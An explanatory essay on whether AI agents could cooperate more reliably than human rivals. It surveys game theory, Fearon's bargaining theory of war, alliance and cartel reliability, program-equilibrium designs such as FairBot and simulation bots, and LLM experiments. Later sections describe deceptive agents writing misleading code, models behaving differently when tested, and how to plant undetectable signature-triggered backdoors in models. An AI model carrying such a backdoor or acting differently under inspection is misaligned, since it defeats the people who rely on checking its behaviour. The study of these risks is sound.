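# Could AI agents cooperate more reliably than human competitors have?

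## Why has cooperation between human competitors so often failed?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Agents with different principals have to deal with one another, for example to haggle over a price, share a resource or divide up a job. They then face the old problem that each side could gain from a joint arrangement but could often gain more by breaking it while the other side keeps to it.

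Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study this problem in people, firms and states since the mid-twentieth century. AI researchers borrow its models to ask whether software could cooperate more reliably. Unlike people, software agents might read each other's code before deciding whether to trust each other, or merge into a single successor and have nothing left to bargain over. Whether any of this would help depends on why cooperation between people failed.

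### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the ways round it

The usual model of the difficulty of cooperating is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
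|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Neither player has to be malicious or confused, and even players who would gladly sign a contract to cooperate will defect if they have no way to make one.

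The simplest human remedy is to deal with the same party repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout gives each player an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now gives 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when δ is at least one half. Cooperation also depends on neither player knowing which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

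Cooperation is harder with more competitors. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the basic condition for cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. In a cartel of n firms, a firm that undercuts its partners takes the whole industry's profit for one period and afterwards loses its 1/n share. If the industry carries on indefinitely, staying in the cartel pays only when δ, the value a firm places on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

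For repetition to sustain cooperation, each side also has to see what the other did, and firms often can't. When the market price falls, a cartel member may not know whether a partner cheated or demand was weak. In some of the models that Levenstein and Suslow survey, firms have to respond to every large fall in price with a price war, even when nobody cheated, because otherwise firms could cheat without being punished.

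Reputation extends the remedy to strangers. B cooperates with A today because C is watching and may deal with B next year. There is some evidence that states behave this way. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012) used treaty records from 1816 to 2000 and found that a history of upholding agreements made a state significantly more likely to join later alliances.

Outside enforcement is the most dependable remedy where it exists. If a court fines every defector more than 1, cooperating becomes the better choice in the table whatever the other player does. But competitors often have no court to go to. A cartel cannot sue a member for selling too cheaply, and states have no government above them.

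In some conflicts, repetition does not help at all. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can threaten to punish a betrayal later, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead. Without a sheriff, they may fail to keep the peace.

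### Why rational rivals go to war

War is the most destructive failure of cooperation, and Fearon's article is the standard account of how it could happen between rational opponents. He starts from the premise that fighting destroys things both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented a bargain that would have been better for both sides, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

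Take a prize worth 20. If A and B fight, A wins it with probability 0.9, and the war costs each side 1. For A, war is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. For B it is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. Any split that gives A between 17 and 19, and B the rest, beats war for both. In Fearon's general form, with the prize scaled to 1, A's chance of victory written as p and the costs as c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is just the sum of the two costs, so it exists however lopsided the contest is. (The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the parties can divide the prize finely.)

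Fearon offers three reasons why the parties might still fight. One is private information combined with an incentive to lie about it. Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 1 or only 0.2. A low-cost B refuses any deal that leaves it less than 1.8, while a high-cost B settles for 1. A can demand 18.2, which either kind of B will accept, or 19, which only a high-cost B will accept. A low-cost B would fight instead, and war is worth 17 to A. If A thinks B is 80 percent likely to have the high cost, demanding 19 is worth 18.6 on average, so A demands it and accepts a 20 percent chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because a high-cost B would say the same. Fearon proves more generally that when B can make any claim without penalty, and A does not pick its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says, so talking does not change the risk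 of war.

His main example is the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on German leaders, who had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings believable by doing something a bluffing state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising its army, but such steps bring war nearer.

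Private knowledge of strength can make cooperation fail in a similar way. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would hold out for 19 of the 20, and no split could satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge to persuade the Russians. They had no reason to believe a bare assertion, and showing them how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

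Fearon's other main reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. If the parties agree to split the earlier prize of 20 into 18 for A and 2 for B, A can put its 18 out of B's reach and then threaten war over the remaining 2. That second war would be worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to A, so the threat is credible, and B would do better to hand over the 2 than to fight for it. B therefore expects the deal to leave it with nothing. Fighting at the outset is worth 1 to B, so B fights, and the war destroys 2 units of value that the two sides could have shared. The only deals that survive are those that leave B with between 1 and about 1.1, because so small an amount isn't worth a second war to A. If A's share also makes it strong enough to be sure of winning the next war, even those deals fail. Fearon explains the Winter War of 1939 partly in this way.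 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused in large part because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

A different commitment problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B compete for a prize that yields 1 every year, both value each year at 0.9 of the one before, and B loses 1 by fighting. B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but from next year on with probability only 0.3. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, A will use its new strength to cut B's share to 0.2 a year, the most B could then get by fighting. Even if A gives B all of this year's income to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each, and both would prefer that to war, but A cannot bind its future self to it. In general, B attacks when δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>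 > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning now and later, c<sub>B</sub> is B's loss from fighting, and δ is the weight on the following year. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power in this way, though Fearon thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war and did not cause it by itself.

Fearon's remaining explanation is the indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He considers it logically possible but weak, because rivals can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did over construction contracts. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and the example supports this. If the prize of 20 can't be divided, A and B could roll a ten-sided die for it, with A winning on nine of the faces. That gives each the same odds as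 a war and spares both the cost of fighting. But if A loses the roll, it has nothing, and a war is still worth 17 to it, so it attacks. B therefore ends up with the prize only if it wins both the roll and the war, a chance of one in a hundred.

Fearon deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who order wars whose harm falls on others, though he says both are very important in practice. A problem like the second can clearly arise whenever an agent, human or not, acts for a principal.

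### How often people have kept their agreements

Military alliances are a reasonable place to measure how often cooperation has failed, because no higher authority enforces them and keeping them is burdensome.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that states honoured their alliances 74.5 percent of the time when war tested them, in data ending in 1945. They note that the previously accepted figure was about 25 percent. Most of the difference comes from checking what each treaty required. Earlier researchers had asked only whether a state joined its ally's war, but many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation, or apply only to a particular enemy or region, so a state could stay out of an ally's war without breaking its treaty.

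Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, lowered the estimate again. They extended the data to 2003 and found that states fulfilled 50 percent of their alliance commitments in war, with a sharp difference between earlier and later periods. Their figure for defence pacts alone is 41 percent, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring Alliance Reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* gives a higher estimate of about two-thirds over two hundred years. It also finds that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with many members, but attributes this to a small number of closely related cases.

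All these rates probably understate how useful the promises were. Storm points out that an alliance enters the data only when a war breaks out, so one that deterred every attacker never counts as a success. Help short of joining the war doesn't count either. By this method, the United States has fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since 1945, which is hard to reconcile with how long most of those alliances have lasted. Allies seem to have kept between half and three-quarters of the promises that were tested by war, though there is real doubt about the period since 1945.

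Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states tended to break alliance commitments when their power or their way of making policy had changed since they made them, and that major powers and non-democracies did so more often. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a paper from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, disputes the finding about democracies and instead emphasizes strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege. Both explanations fit Fearon's commitment problem better than simple bad faith, since the promise was often worth keeping when the state made it.

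Cooperation also often fails in cartels, where money is at stake. In the samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed in 2006, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, and about five years was typical. Many cartels collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten, and a few last for decades (the De Beers diamond cartel held for about a century before its first breakdown). Newer figures are similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers 120 cartels that the Brazilian competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, and around a fifth ended in less than three months. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, cites an average of eight years for a sample of cartels from the 1990s. Many of these samples contain only detected cartels, and nobody knows how the others differ.

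Some cartels collapse because members cheat, as the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests, but Levenstein and Suslow found that they more often failed because new firms entered the market or members couldn't agree on new terms when conditions changed. The cartels that lasted tended to spend heavily on monitoring one another, through joint sales agencies or regular reports, and to have a procedure for revising the deal. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) later found that cartels with a scheme for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Punishment keeps everyone honest in the theory of repeated games, but having to use it in practice seems to be a sign that the arrangement is already failing.

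### The dispute over AI agents

People cooperate unevenly, and one well-known fear is that competing AI agents would do much worse. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes how unrestrained competition gradually eliminates whatever does not help a competitor win. AI agents can copy themselves quickly, so competition among them could be fierce, and they might lose any kindness or fairness their makers gave them because it put them at a disadvantage.

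The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that human cooperative values came from fierce competition. A group whose members help one another beats individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Societies later turned these drives into teachable ideas such as duty and justice. On this view, such values aren't unique to humans, and a population of competing AI agents might develop something similar.

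It would do so only under certain conditions, and Millidge lists them:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Their dealings can leave both sides better off.
- Deception and defection are possible, but the group can hold them in check.
- Agents remember one another and carry reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to make arrangements.
- They cannot compute the best move in every case, and so rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

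The last condition is the least obvious. People follow a rule against stealing partly because working out each time whether theft would benefit them is too difficult and risky. An agent with enough computing power could work it out each time. It might still cooperate nearly always, but it would do so by repeatedly calculating whether to defect, and it would have no values in the sense that moral philosophers use the word.

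AI agents could also fail to meet other conditions for cooperation. If some agents were far more capable than the rest, they would have little need for partners, although Millidge points out that overpowering all rivals together takes far more strength than overpowering any one of them. Agents with single-minded goals would have fewer opportunities to trade. People want many things and can usually find something to exchange, but an agent that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers may have little to offer each other.

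Even so, Millidge expects AI agents to cooperate better than people do. They could pass internal states to one another directly, losing far less information than speech does. They could remember a betrayal indefinitely and plan over very long periods, which removes the temptation to betray a partner in the last round of dealings. They could inspect one another's code and internal activity, whereas people can judge each other only by faces and behaviour. They could also combine their goals or merge. Large human organisations stay limited in size because a ruler has to send out generals and tax collectors who have ambitions of their own, but an AI agent could send a copy of itself. He adds that more intelligent agents might see more often that fighting wastes what they could share.

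These are conjectures, and he presents the later part of the talk as speculation. The human record supports some of them better than others. Better inspection would directly address the problem of private information that Fearon describes. If Germany had been able to see Russian intentions in July 1914, it would have had reason to believe the warning of 21 July. Inspection would help agents in this way only if their ability to read one another improves faster than their ability to hide things, which nobody has shown. It would also help less with newcomers and quarrels over new terms, which broke up most cartels, than with cheating.

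Long horizons are the most doubtful item on the list. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, patience supports cooperation because each player fears losing future gains. In Fearon's model of a rising rival, patience encourages attack instead. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the term c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)² shrinks towards zero, so a sufficiently patient agent attacks if it expects even a slight permanent decline, because the losses from a weaker position would continue for ever while those from war occur once. An immortal agent that expected to be overtaken and could not bind its rival to an agreement would have more reason to strike early than any human government has had.

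## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate where people could not?

With repetition, reputation and courts, a player who defects now is penalized later. These remedies can't help Fearon's gunslingers, whose game has no later stage. But a program can read another program's code before either acts, so it can respond to a planned betrayal in the same round. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, a set of slides on AI agent design, Conitzer counts this among the techniques for cooperation that do not fit humans.

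### Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves

Tennenholtz (2004) formalized the idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs all the programs together. Because the programs are stored as files, each one can read the others' code and choose its move based on it. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of submitting programs.

His solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. A can't get 3, because B's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. So neither player gains by switching programs, even though they play only once and no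 court enforces cooperation.

The same method works in any game, with any number of players. They all submit one text, which contains a move for each player and also a punishment for each player, to be carried out by the others if that player's text is different. Tennenholtz proves that players can sustain almost any outcome in this way. The outcome only has to be one that their strategies can produce, and it has to give each player at least what that player could secure with all the others working against it. A cartel whose members submitted such programs would not need the patience that repetition demands, because a firm that planned to undercut the rest would meet the price war in the same period. (The theorem does not single out a fair outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, and so is an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A does so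 half the time, which gives A 2.5 and B only 1.)

Copy-matching breaks easily. If A adds a comment to its program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is. Two programmers who wrote the same rule in different programming languages would also end up with 1 each. They could give their programs a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that somebody then has to decide in advance which programs belong on it. They expect a population of copy-matching programs to split into cliques that cooperate internally but defect against one another.

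The players therefore have to agree on one exact text beforehand. They don't need to enforce the agreement, because a player who expects the other to submit that text does best by submitting it too. But rivals who have never communicated have no way to agree on a text.

### Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program whose move depended on what the opponent would do, regardless of how the opponent's code was written. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof is a formal derivation from the axioms of arithmetic, which is possible because logicians know how to translate statements about programs into statements about numbers.

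The original FairBot has unlimited time to look for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a version with a limit, called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches all strings of up to k characters for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so DUPOC defects and gets 1.

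The outcome is much less obvious when two copies of DUPOC meet. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would fit this rule. One might well expect defection, because each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on forever, which could not fit into k characters.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. This reasoning uses only the text of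 the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out and prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S, so the programs find a proof when they search for one, and they cooperate.

The theorem may look like a trick, but its proof is short. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself and reads "if L is provable, then S is true". (Arithmetic allows such sentences, because it can encode statements about its own proofs.)

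1. Suppose that L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L is provable.
2. From L, together with the fact that L is provable, S follows. So if L is provable, S is provable as well.
3. By assumption, the system can prove that if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives S.

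Both programs can find the same finite argument about the two texts, so neither has to trace the other's search and there is no infinite regress. The argument must fit within the limit k, so the result for DUPOC needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and it holds when k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since rebuilt the theory in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by machine. They note that two copies of DUPOC are also a program equilibrium. If A submits some other program, it either cooperates with B's DUPOC and earns at most 2, or defects, in which case B's search fails and A earns 1.

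The result depends on which move requires a proof. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD both defect when k, the limit on proof length, is large enough, even though CUPOD sounds like the friendlier program and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. To see why, let S be the statement that both copies defect. If S is provable, each copy can find a proof that the other defects, so both defect and S is true. Löb's theorem then makes S provable. When k is small, CUPOD can fail to detect defection. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty for that proof.

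Proof-based programs don't share the weakness of copy-matching. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with versions that use somewhat different axioms. Barasz and colleagues instead fault FairBot for cooperating with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. The second proof needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that consistent axioms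 of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

The main practical objection is the amount of computation the search requires. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more 300-character strings than atoms in the observable universe. Practical theorem provers use heuristics to try likely proofs first, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for those provers too. But no method can predict what every possible program will do, so a proof-based program will sometimes defect against an opponent that would have cooperated.

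### Programs that run each other

A program could avoid proofs by running its opponent's code to see what it does. But if A's program runs B's, and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this by adding a little randomness. With a small probability e, his program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

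When two copies of the program meet, A's usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on, but each run has a chance e of cooperating outright. When one does, every program above it in the chain copies that move, so two copies always cooperate. The chain contains 1/e runs on average, or 20 if e is 0.05. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move.

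Whether this is an equilibrium depends on e. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose that A submits Oesterheld's program and B submits some program that cooperates with it with probability p. A's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, so B's expected payoff is

1 + 2[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p.

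If e is below 1/2, B's payoff rises with p, so B does best by cooperating for certain, which earns it 2. Oesterheld's program does that. If e is 1/2, B gets 2 whatever it does. If e is above 1/2, B does best by always defecting, which earns it more than 2. Two copies of the program are therefore an equilibrium when e is at most 1/2.

A smaller e makes the program safer but slower. Against an opponent that always defects, the program gets 1 − e on average and the defector gets 1 + 2e, or 0.95 and 1.1 when e is 0.05. Raising e to 0.25 cuts the average chain from 20 runs to 4, but the program then gets only 0.75 against a defector, which gets 1.5.

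The table compares the average payoffs of the four programs, with e at 0.1 and enough room for the proofs.

| Program | Against its exact copy | Against the same rule, written differently | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

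*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot and the simulation program can also cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. The simulation program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. This conditional is again the premise of Löb's theorem, so the proof exists. Two designers' programs could therefore cooperate even if the designers had never spoken and had chosen different methods.

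Simulation gets harder with more players. With three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more. If they all randomise separately, the expected number of runs is infinite unless e is above 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extend the method to larger groups, but they show that without a shared source of randomness it can't sustain every outcome that copy-matching can.

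### Tournaments and experiments

These theorems describe what happens when players submit particular programs. They don't guarantee that people or AI agents would think of those programs, or that the programs would do well when paired with unfamiliar ones.

Code reading went badly in an early test, a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse opponents failed so thoroughly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and played randomly. Programs had to deal with whatever code the other entrants wrote, and a program that reasons well about its own copy may be unable to do anything useful with a stranger's tangled code. The next such tournament gave entrants a safe, built-in way to simulate an opponent.

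Language models can read code of that kind much better than a short program can. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the strategies. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. It scored 84.2 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. All the models did worse on strategies that involve chance. These models are now well behind the frontier, so current ones would probably score higher.

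In a second experiment, one model, Kimi K2, wrote all the programs. Two agents each submitted a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents then read each other's code and submitted new versions. This cycle ran ten times, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The game was either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

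The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over the population from every starting point.

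This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may appear. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten submissions and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which depends only on past moves. So the agents mostly cooperated through repetition, which people can also do. The main comparisons are also between agents with different instructions, not between visible and hidden code, so they do not show how much reading the code contributed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment by Hutter in which agents trained by reinforcement learning could see each other's inner workings and still did not converge on cooperation.

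Glass's own experiment replaces code with prose. It uses the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Each strategy is a short document that all the players can read. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides whether the dictator, following its own document, would split a sum of 60 equally or keep it all. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Glass counts money on a logarithmic scale, so a dictator who shares loses 0.68 points and the recipient gains 3.43. A player can therefore share about five times for each time another player shares with it and still break even.

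The winning strategy, with 59.1 points, shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing earned 48.1 and always taking earned 40.4, the two lowest scores. When Glass varied the payoffs, conditional strategies kept their lead as long as mutual sharing earned more points than mutual taking.

The same circularity arises here as with FairBot. When each of two players will share only if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their strategies. Löb's theorem settles the matter for FairBot, but it doesn't apply to strategies written in prose. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model's disposition rather than to anything in the strategies. Other models mostly made the same decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78.

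Two of the best strategies took from each other, although both were willing to share with cooperators. One punishes anyone who shares with players that always take, on the grounds that such sharing helps exploiters survive. The other protects unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who would take from them. Each strategy required its player to punish behavior that the other required. Glass simulated selection among the nine strategies. When selection was strong, about 80 percent of starting populations ended with the unconditional sharers extinct, and about 20 percent ended with them protected. Strategies that always take died out in both cases. So agents that can read each other perfectly and intend to reward cooperation can still fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third party.

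Players in this game cannot publish one strategy and follow another, because the model works out every move from the published document. The results are therefore about which rules are worth publishing if they are binding.

### Agents that are not short programs

An AI agent today is usually a neural network with billions of numerical weights, together with its instructions and whatever it has read so far. Each of the three methods has a different problem when applied to such an agent.

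Copy-matching carries over to AI agents only in a narrow sense. Comparing two files of weights is as simple as comparing two lines of code, so two copies of one model could recognise each other. But agents that work for different principals have different instructions, so they would not match if the comparison included those instructions. Comparing only the weights would not show that the other agent will cooperate, because either principal could tell its copy to defect.

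Proof-based programs would still be safe from exploitation by agents built on large language models, but they would rarely cooperate with them. Nobody can prove in general how a large language model will act in a complicated situation, so a program that waited for a proof would defect against nearly every such agent. It would do no better than players in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, who can't read each other's code.

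Simulation looks more practical because it requires only a runnable copy of the other agent. But each run of a large agent on a long task is expensive, which favours a larger e and so increases losses to defectors. A seller that gives the buyer a working copy of itself also lets the buyer find out the lowest price it would accept. Japan faced the same difficulty with its war plans in 1904.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input, because there are too many of them and quite different weights can produce the same behaviour. Their agents instead express strategies as source code, which a language model reads and responds to. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players' interests largely coincide in such games, so these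 results show that agents can adapt to each other's code, but are little evidence of whether they would resist a temptation to defect.

Real agents could probably apply the theorems most directly by writing a short program for the occasion. Two agents that wanted to share disk space (Tennenholtz's example) could each submit a few lines of code to a computer they both trust, which would run them. The agents could be opaque, as long as the submitted code controlled the disk space. This works less well for a decision that depends on judgement, such as whether a partner has done a job properly, because the judgement won't fit into a few lines.

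If agents instead rely on language models to interpret each other's code or stated strategies, they lose the guarantee that made proof-based programs safe. When DUPOC fails to understand an opponent, it defects, at worst missing a chance to cooperate. A language model that misreads an opponent can also cooperate with a defector. Even the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test misjudged one in eight strategies, though none had been written to mislead it. In their second experiment, agents allowed to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead its readers. Imperfect information may still be useful, since Duclaux and colleagues find that programs with only partial information about each other can sustain some cooperation, and more as the information improves.

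## How much can one AI agent verify about another?

Copy-matching, proof search and simulation work only if the code an agent reads is the code the other agent will run, and if reading or running that code can show how the other agent will act. An agent can't safely assume either when the other agent is a large neural network on somebody else's computer.

Suppose agent A offers agent B a deal and hands over its weights for inspection. B has to predict how a model with those weights will behave. It also has to check that A's computers are running those weights, and that there are no other copies of A that the deal does not bind. If B fails at any one of these, A can cheat.

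### How reliable an inspection has to be

B doesn't need certainty. Suppose that each agent inspects the other, cooperates if the other passes and defects if it fails. An honest agent always passes, and an agent that intends to defect passes with probability m. An honest A gets 2. A defecting A gets 3 if it passes and 1 if B catches it, which comes to 3m + (1 − m) = 1 + 2m on average. Honesty is at least as good as long as this is no more than 2, so cooperation holds when

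m ≤ (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

An inspection that misses nearly half of all cheats is therefore good enough. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 101, A expects 1 + 100m from defecting, so m must be at most 1/100. Inspection that works well for routine trade could be useless where a single betrayal is decisive, as it is for Fearon's gunslingers.

False alarms do less damage. If an honest A fails 5 percent of the time and both sides then defect, honesty is worth 1.95 instead of 2. This lowers the limit on m from 0.5 to 0.475 with the small prize and from 0.01 to 0.0095 with the large one.

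Since A chooses what to submit, the relevant pass rate is that of the best-disguised defector A could build. A test that catches nearly all ordinary defectors may still have an m close to 1 against one designed to beat it.

### What the weights will do

Researchers cannot yet identify a network's intentions from the billions of numbers that make up its weights, even though the weights describe the network completely and exactly. AI agents reading each other's weights would face the same difficulty unless they became much better at this research than people are, as optimists expect. Sceptics compare the idea to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans, which is a little unfair because a brain scan gives only a blurred picture of the brain.

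B can also copy the file and run it in invented situations, which nobody can do with a brain. But B sees only how A behaves in the situations B invents. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, A could behave differently on every other input without B noticing. Testing deters cheating only if A can't tell a test from an actual deal.

Even an inspector that tests a model widely could miss a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when the input contains a secret pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

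They show how to put such a backdoor into any model, using digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model looks for a valid signature in its input and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce such an input, so nobody who only queries the model can find a single case where it differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training. An agent built this way could pass every test B devised and then defect when its principal sent it a signed message.

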